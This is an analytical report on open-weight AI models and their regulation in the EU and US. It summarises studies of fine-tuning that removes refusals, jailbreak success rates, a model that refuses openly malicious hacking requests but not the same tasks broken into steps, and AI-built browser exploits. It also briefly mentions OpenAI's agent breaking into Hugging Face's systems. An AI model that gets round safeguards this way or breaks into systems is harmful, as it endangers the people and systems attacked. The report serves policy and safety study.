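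Kapoor and colleagues concluded that too little research existed to establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Earlier studies disagreed partly because they covered different steps of risk assessment and made different assumptions. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, similarly found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule out future ones, and it advised the government to monitor the risks. Opponents of SB 1047 could fairly cite both as reasons to wait, but neither concluded that open models were safe in general.

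OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imitated a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed o3 model and, in biology, with open models from three Chinese companies.

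In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little biological risk but would not significantly advance the frontier. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most of the biology tests.

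OpenAI was evaluating its own model, and most of its tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. But its comparison with other open models was probably biased against gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same attack training. They acknowledged that better data and tools might have made the altered model more capable.

Wallace and colleagues' warning about successive releases is more important for regulation. If each new model scores 4 points higher than the best open model before it, every release looks like a minor addition, but five in a row add 20 points. They therefore recommended judging absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

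Tests of hacking ability in 2026 support this. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI models, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June, reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, which appeared a month later, reached step 17 and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed American models reached step 28.5 on average.

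Kimi K3 therefore adds a good deal of risk compared with GLM-5.2 and apparently none compared with the closed models. But the institutes tested the closed models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do, so those models are a fair baseline only to the extent that criminals can get past their safeguards. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so even complete success does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

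Z.AI released the more capable GLM-5.3 in August. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that, in an experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI, the model built working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developer had published but not yet delivered to users. This is stronger evidence than a test on a simulated network, because millions of people use Firefox.

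It is harder to tell how much harm has followed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that there was little public evidence of major change more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. By 30 October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, Lambert still largely held this view but was "nervous about it", and conceded that the word "fine" had understated the disruption to come. Lambert also noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The disclosures do not settle the question, because defenders also use AI to look for flaws, and the public rarely learns which model an attacker used.

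There is more evidence about which biological AI tools are available than about their effects. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of a report by an international panel of experts, gives figures from a survey of 375 such tools. Of the best-performing tools, 23 percent had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open-source, so about one in seven of the best-performing tools was both. Only 3 percent of the 375 had any safeguards. These figures do not establish that any tool has made an attack easier in practice, and OpenAI's results for gpt-oss do not apply to specialised biological tools.

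### How long safeguards last after release

Developers are largely right that they cannot maintain safeguards on other people's copies of their models, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* confirmed in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further and reduced its refusals to nearly zero without harming its performance on general tests.

Some open models also have weak safeguards before anyone modifies them. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American institute CAISI, reports that the unmodified model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of ten hacking tasks that it was asked to carry out step by step, without an openly malicious purpose. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught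 the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more, even if others might later modify the weights.

In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and was comparing GLM-5.3 with its own product, but its result is consistent with the findings on GLM-5.2.

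Closed models have weaknesses too. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of techniques that worked broadly against closed models from xAI and Google. Unlike developers of open models, xAI and Google can repair their models for every user once someone reports a weakness.

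An alternative is to keep dangerous material out of the model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text that could help with biological weapons. They then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this further training more than ten times as well as models given safeguards after their initial training, and the filtering did not noticeably harm other abilities.

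The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. The models were also small, and the attack was modest. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the usual approximation. A million dollars would buy roughly 10^24 FLOP at mid-2024 prices, about 80,000 times as much. The attacker in OpenAI's study could therefore have afforded to train for far longer, though there might not have been enough useful text to train on.

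A developer also has to filter training data thoroughly. OpenAI used only about half the usual amount of several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that this made little difference. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut. Filtering out hacking knowledge is probably even harder, because much of it is ordinary programming knowledge.

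The evidence therefore supports relieving open-model developers of duties to maintain safeguards after release, but not of duties to filter training data or to test a model with its refusals removed.

### Competition, scrutiny and defence

Supporters of open models can point to measured differences in price. At the developers' listed prices, a 100-million-token run on one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The difference is smaller when the closed model is also cheap. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar abilities, and found that DeepSeek's model cost less on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

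Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the best open model scores three points below the leading closed model on one index, at 60 percent of the price. Customers clearly have cheaper options, and the low prices also help attackers, but the comparison does not show that open models have made closed developers charge less. Prices also fall because chips and training methods improve, so to test for that effect, researchers would need to compare the prices of closed models that faced strong open rivals with those of similar models that did not.

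The best example of outside scrutiny is the same evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with closed models about two months old. The American institute, which did not need DeepSeek's permission, ran the weights on its own servers, used some non-public tests, and found that the model was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. But government institutes can also test closed models, sometimes in versions the public cannot use, so openness matters more for universities and small companies that have no such access.

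Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information on training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. This limited outside scrutiny, because people with the weights could test the models' behavior but often could not find out what data the models were trained on.

There is less evidence that open models help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agent broke into its systems in July 2026. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. One successful defence does not show whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models overall.

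The largest measured gain for defenders came from a closed model. Fasano and colleagues report that selected organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software after Anthropic gave them early access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. Defenders can therefore benefit greatly from AI without open weights if the developer gives them access. Open models are more useful to defenders without such access and to organisations that cannot send their data to another company.

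### Models withheld from the EU and models released

Opponents of regulation often cite Meta's decisions to keep some of its models out of the EU. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which can process images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. The terms for the Llama 3.2 vision models, released that September, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, although Europeans could use products others had built on the models. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had the same restriction.

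Meta's difficulty in 2024 was with data protection law, so a broader open-source exemption in the AI Act would not have solved it. Weeks before the announcement, Ireland's data protection regulator had asked Meta to pause its plans to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta still intended to release the multimodal models in Britain, where the law is nearly the same, because it saw less uncertainty there. If Meta's explanation is accurate, this suggests that the behaviour of regulators mattered at least as much as the text of the law, but a company lobbying against regulation has a reason to blame it in public.

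These cases are still good evidence that European rules can affect where a company offers a model, because the same models were available elsewhere. They do not show that the rules reduced the number of open models worldwide.

Developers have published many large models since the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss that month, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI released more models over the winter. Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was one of the largest open-weight models ever released, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Mistral published Large 4 in October and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, both after the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules.

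The rules evidently did not stop open release altogether, but nobody can tell from this record what effect they had, because nobody knows which models companies would have published under different rules. Many of the releases came from Chinese companies, which may worry less about European fines than companies with large sales in Europe do. Several of the models appear to fall below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so their developers did not face the strictest duties. SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases, the rule that opponents feared most, never took effect.

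Meta's turn towards closed models with Muse Spark is just as hard to interpret. Meta also kept Muse Spark closed in the United States, so European law alone probably does not explain the decision, although a global company might apply one cautious policy everywhere. Meta might also have wanted to charge for access or keep its methods from competitors.

Researchers could learn more by comparing the same developer's decisions across regions or on either side of a regulatory threshold. For instance, a cluster of open models just below 10^25 FLOP would suggest that developers were avoiding the EU's stricter tier, though it might also form because smaller companies' budgets limit them to about that much compute.

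### How far open models trail closed ones

The latest estimate is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026). Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score on an index that combines many tests. By this measure, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

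The lag grows every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights appeared on 4 November, and the other 29 days have passed since then. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other estimates vary with the date and the tests. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, as cited in CFG's *Beyond the binary*. *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's later findings, gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For hacking ability, AISI estimated 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported 6 to 7 months in *The Epoch Brief*, but warned that some scores came from only a few tests.

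The lag also tends to be longer on private tests, which developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of tests and finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on the private ones and 4 to 6 months on the public ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, and the answers can end up in the training data by accident. An estimate based mainly on public tests may therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

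The American institute's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a statistical model first developed for school examinations. It gives every AI model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in what AI models can do. The institute scores models on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed about 93 percent of the time.

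### What a short lag means for a threshold

Some laws exempt open models only up to a certain level of capability. If that level is fixed, the best open models will pass it a few months after the best closed ones. Their developers would soon lose the exemption, while developers of weaker models would keep it. Regulators and defenders have those months to learn how people misuse the closed models before anyone can download models with similar capabilities. Legislators rarely change a law that quickly, so they would have to decide in advance what happens when an open model reaches the threshold.

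A threshold that rises with the frontier has the opposite problem. Under the EU's definition of systemic risk, a developer that is always a few months behind could argue that its models never match the most advanced ones, even if they become more dangerous in absolute terms. In October, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, 11 points below the leaders but above GPT-5.4, OpenAI's closed model from March.

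Thresholds based on training compute can miss capable open models altogether. Epoch AI publishes compute estimates alongside scores on its general capability index:

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 126 |
| Grok 4, closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 147 |
| GPT-5, closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 150 |
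| gpt-oss-120b, open | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5, open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 148 |

All three open models fall below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, yet they score far higher than GPT-4, which exceeds it. Kimi K2.5 scores within two points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative and gives wide ranges for the scores, so small differences mean little. But the open models' actual compute would have to be roughly twice the estimates for any of them to cross the threshold.

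Abolishing the open-source exemption would not close this gap, because closed developers below the threshold do not have to assess systemic risks either. The Commission would have to lower the threshold or designate individual models below it. Designation should ideally happen before release, but this is difficult because developers do not have to notify the Commission of such models.

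## How the groups' interests and demands compare

The companies, non-profits and investors that defended open models made many of the same arguments, but they wanted open models for different reasons and asked for different kinds of relief. The table shows their positions on the EU's AI Act and California's SB 1047.

| Group | What it gains from open models | Relief it put first | Duties it accepted | Brussels and Sacramento |
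|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Outside improvements to its technology, and pressure on rivals that sell access | No rules for foundation models in Brussels, fewer burdens on open developers in Sacramento | Voluntary ones | Sought fewer duties in both, but relied more on openness in Sacramento |
| Hugging Face | More models to host and more customers for paid services | Free sharing on public repositories, and duties that small teams can meet | Documentation, data governance and risk assessment | Asked for amendments in both |
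| Non-profit open-source groups | Models to study and build on without a large budget | Duties in proportion to a developer's means | Much the same as Hugging Face | Mozilla and EleutherAI sought changes in both, most others worked on the EU |
| Investors | Cheap models for start-ups, and stakes in companies that publish them | No liability for what others do with a model | None specified | Campaigned mainly in Sacramento |

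An argument can be correct even if the organisation making it stands to profit, so these interests are only a reason to examine the evidence more closely. An organisation's conduct is more informative than its interests, especially when following its stated principle costs it money.

### Meta's free models

Meta makes almost all its money from advertising. In July 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would a closed developer's, because selling access to AI models was not Meta's business. He also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system. Meta loses few sales by offering a good free model, which gives customers of OpenAI or Anthropic an alternative.

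Meta's requests in Brussels fit this interest better than a principle about openness. Its first choice was no rules for foundation models, which would have helped closed developers just as much, and an exemption for open models was its fallback. A company concerned mainly with open models would have asked for the exemption first. The duties Meta accepted were voluntary. For example, its February 2025 policy said it would keep a model private if its own tests showed a high risk of catastrophic misuse.

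Meta has not been consistent about releasing its models openly. It published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025. Three months later, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open as AI approached superintelligence. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model.

Meta may have kept Muse Spark closed because of what the model could do, in which case it accepted the reasoning behind a duty to test models before release. Its reasons may instead have been commercial, which would mean that openness was a strategy it could drop when its market position changed. Neither explanation refutes the case for open models, but legislators who grant an exemption cannot count on Meta to keep releasing open models in return.

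### Hugging Face and the non-profits

Hugging Face hosts public models for free and charges companies for extras such as private storage and computing power to run the models. More open releases bring it more visitors and customers, while a law that made uploading risky would shrink the supply of models. Its 2023 request that sharing on public repositories not bring a developer under the AI Act closely matched these interests.

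But in the joint paper of July 2023, Hugging Face also accepted baseline duties that did nothing for its business, so a wish for more uploads doesn't fully explain its position. Its objections to the Code of Practice showed that its support for risk assessment had limits, but they are consistent with its older argument that the law should only require what small teams can manage.

The non-profits had less money at stake and much less capacity to comply. Paperwork that Meta's lawyers could finish in a week might have ended a volunteer project, so these groups worried more about fixed costs than about strict standards. In the 2023 paper, EleutherAI and its co-signers also asked for the Act's research exception to allow limited testing in real-world conditions, which reflects the needs of people who experiment with models.

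Size thresholds protect small groups such as EleutherAI better than an open-source exemption does. SB 1047 would not have covered EleutherAI, which had never spent close to $100 million on a training run. EleutherAI probably objected anyway because small groups often build on models that large companies publish, and would have fewer to build on if those companies stopped.

Mozilla defended binding duties for original developers in Brussels but questioned SB 1047's testing duty in Sacramento. The two positions are compatible because the Brussels duties mostly concerned a developer's own model, whereas SB 1047 also made the original developer responsible for versions that outsiders had made.

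The Open Source Initiative publishes no models. Its influence depends on whether companies and legislators accept its definition of open source, which helps explain why it put so much effort into the question of who may use the term under the Act.

### The investors and Mistral

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator profit when start-ups that build on open weights succeed. Andreessen Horowitz also owns part of Mistral, which publishes open weights. It led a €385 million investment in Mistral in December 2023, announced within days of the political deal on the AI Act. Mistral had lobbied against the Act's rules for models before that investment, and Andreessen Horowitz is not known to have taken part in the lobbying.

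In California, the investors said they were concerned about start-ups and open source. The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning addressed much of the concern about start-ups, but the opposition continued, which weakens the claim that small companies were the main issue. The continued opposition is consistent with a broader view, which Andreessen Horowitz also expressed in its letter, that existing law already covered the harms and that nobody should regulate model development. A firm can hold that view sincerely, but it is not a reason to treat open models differently.

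The sharpest change of position came from Mistral's adviser Cédric O. In 2022, when he was France's digital minister, he told a technology conference that "we need more regulation", even if Europe and the United States ended up with different rules, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A year later, he was campaigning against the AI Act's rules for models. He held shares in Mistral that have reportedly earned €23 million. His view could also have changed because the rules did, since the Parliament had not yet proposed duties for foundation models in 2022, but his financial interest remains a serious possible explanation.

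Mistral had presented lighter rules as a way to build an independent European industry. In February 2024, two months after the deal, it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and would distribute Mistral's models on its servers. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory offers little evidence for this beyond the timing and the impression of some people involved that Microsoft and Google had lobbied less towards the end of the negotiations. The partnership still weakens Mistral's argument about independence. Mistral's record on openness is better, because it published the weights of Large 4 even after the EU's rules became enforceable.

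### The letter of July 2026

All these groups supported a common text in Washington, an open letter on open-weight models. The campaign was set off by Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model close to the American frontier, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* says that reports of a renewed push within the Trump administration to ban Chinese models had appeared four days before the letter.

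The 24 July version of the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026) lists 25 signatories, including Meta, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Mozilla, Mistral and Microsoft. OpenAI joined soon after, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) includes it among 32 signatories. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including EleutherAI, Google and Amazon, according to Microsoft's copy (*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison credits Microsoft with organising the letter.

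The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, and pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools. They did not request an exemption from testing or name any duty they would accept. This made it easy for Mozilla, which had defended binding duties in Brussels, to sign alongside Andreessen Horowitz. The word "premature" also leaves open when a restriction would be timely. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders needed models as capable as the attackers'.

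Many of the letter's signatories earn their money from what people need to use a model, such as Nvidia's chips, Dell's servers and Microsoft's data centres, and cheap models increase demand for all of these. Tom's Hardware wrote that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service. OpenAI and Google, which also signed, do depend on closed models, but signing required little of them because the letter did not commit anyone to publish anything.

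The signatories also defended distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output, while accepting that the law should deal with unlawful copying of closed models. Willison found this defence the only surprising part of the letter. It seems inconsistent with the signatories' own terms. Meta's Llama 2 licence barred people from using the model's output to improve rival language models, though Meta later relaxed this rule. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its output to build competing models.

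### The White House exemption

On 4 August, eleven days after the letter, the White House briefed technology companies on a framework for testing advanced models before release. Three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-source or open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). According to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, companies were to submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art cybersecurity and hacking abilities. Submission was voluntary, but industry executives considered skipping the review risky.

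Accounts differ on foreign models. Ramkumar described an exemption for open models made by US companies, while Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that Chinese open-weight models would not need testing either. Both accounts could be right if the framework covers only closed American models, but Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish the text.

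The letter may have helped to secure the exemption, but the administration already had reasons to favour American open models, which compete with cheap Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, publicly supported the American models around the same time. Meta may not have needed the exemption, since Ramkumar's sources thought that Meta and SpaceX might fall outside the review because their models were not among the most powerful.

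*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers generally did not attend the briefings. In September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. They argued in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that secrecy "disadvantages the work of smaller and open-source labs" and could let the largest companies shape the rules. One of the 28 was R Street, which had organised a coalition against SB 1047. Even an exempt open model might face review later if its capabilities leapt ahead, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), and a developer who has not seen the framework can't tell when that would happen.

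The two exemptions work in nearly opposite ways. The EU's ends once a model poses systemic risk. The American framework from August concerns only the most capable models, so its exemption matters only where the EU's has already ended. If a US company published the weights of a model that matched the best closed ones at hacking, it would have the same Article 55 duties in the EU as a closed developer. Under the August framework, as reported, it could skip the review expected of the closed models' makers.

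While open models trail closed ones by a few months, exempting them makes little difference, because a model behind the state of the art would probably not qualify for review anyway. The exemption starts to matter when an open model catches up, which is also when testing it before release would be most valuable.

The framework may already be out of date. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote that approval before release was in effect the administration's approach by early December. They also reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It is unclear whether open-weight developers are exempt from these newer demands.

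### Anthropic's case against a blanket exemption

Anthropic, the most prominent company not to sign the July letter, replied three days later in a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei did not want to ban open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He proposed mandatory testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, while exempting less capable models from start-ups and universities. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and whether the model behaves as its developer intends.

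Amodei wanted to include open models because developers can hardly monitor or restrict their use and cannot withdraw the weights. The letter's signatories had conceded nearly the same facts, but they expected wide access to help defenders, while Amodei thought it at least as likely to help attackers. The main example was biology, where someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, but developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Amodei wanted tests to settle such questions before release, and acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to agree.

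Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit if testing delayed competing free models. It also supports tighter chip export controls and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which would both hinder Chinese developers of open models. However, its testing rule would also bind Anthropic, and it opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, although a ban would have protected it from competition. Amodei argued that a ban would do little for safety because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

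The law firm Mishcon de Reya was not convinced by the rest of the case. It found the complaint about distillation hard to reconcile with the industry's having faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. It also noted that the summer's most instructive incident, the attack on Hugging Face, came from OpenAI's models and did not involve open weights. The attack shows that closed models need testing, but it is no reason to exempt open ones. Amodei's rule is roughly similar to the EU's, with relief for less capable models and the same safety duties for all the most capable ones.

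### Open weights in Congress

Congress had not passed any of the main frontier AI bills by early December, and those under discussion follow Amodei's approach more closely than the August framework. The July version of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, with no exception for open models. Its main transparency duties applied to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Meta is well above both thresholds, and volunteer groups are far below them.

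The bill mentioned published weights in two places. It required developers to secure only "nonpublic" weights against theft. It also treated releasing an existing model's weights as a reason for more scrutiny, giving it as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that first offered a model through an API and later published its weights would have had to assess the risk again.

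They also dealt with marginal risk by excluding from the definition of catastrophic risk any information that people could already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". To use this exclusion, a developer could have pointed to a textbook or a website, but not to an older open model. That would have made it harder for open developers to justify a series of releases by comparing each one with the last.

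The compute threshold left a larger gap. Epoch AI estimates that the leading open models of late 2025 and early 2026 took about a twentieth of the 10^26 operations needed to reach it, and the bill let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it. An open model could therefore have escaped the bill without any exemption. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues report that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

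Their comparison mentions no open-weight exemption in the two stronger proposals either. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Both checks would happen while the developer still holds the only copies, so an open developer could comply. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could be much harder on an open developer if it covered copies that other people run or have modified.

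An earlier bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), did favour open source. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission to require public information about training data and algorithms, but fully open-source models would be exempt, according to LegisLetter's summary of the bill, *H.R. 8094* (2026). The exemption's effect would depend on what "fully" means. If developers had to publish their training data to qualify, the exemption would spare them little, because they would already have disclosed much of what the bill requires. If releasing the weights under a permissive licence were enough, they could withhold the information the bill is meant to make public. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs backed both this bill and the SAFE AI Act, so they were willing to exempt open models from disclosure but apparently not from safety testing.

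On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that had opposed SB 1047 unless legislators amended it, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. It cited lower costs across many industries (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). This argument is based on customers' needs. Congress could preserve their access and still require tests before release, as long as the tests and the liability did not lead developers to stop publishing models.
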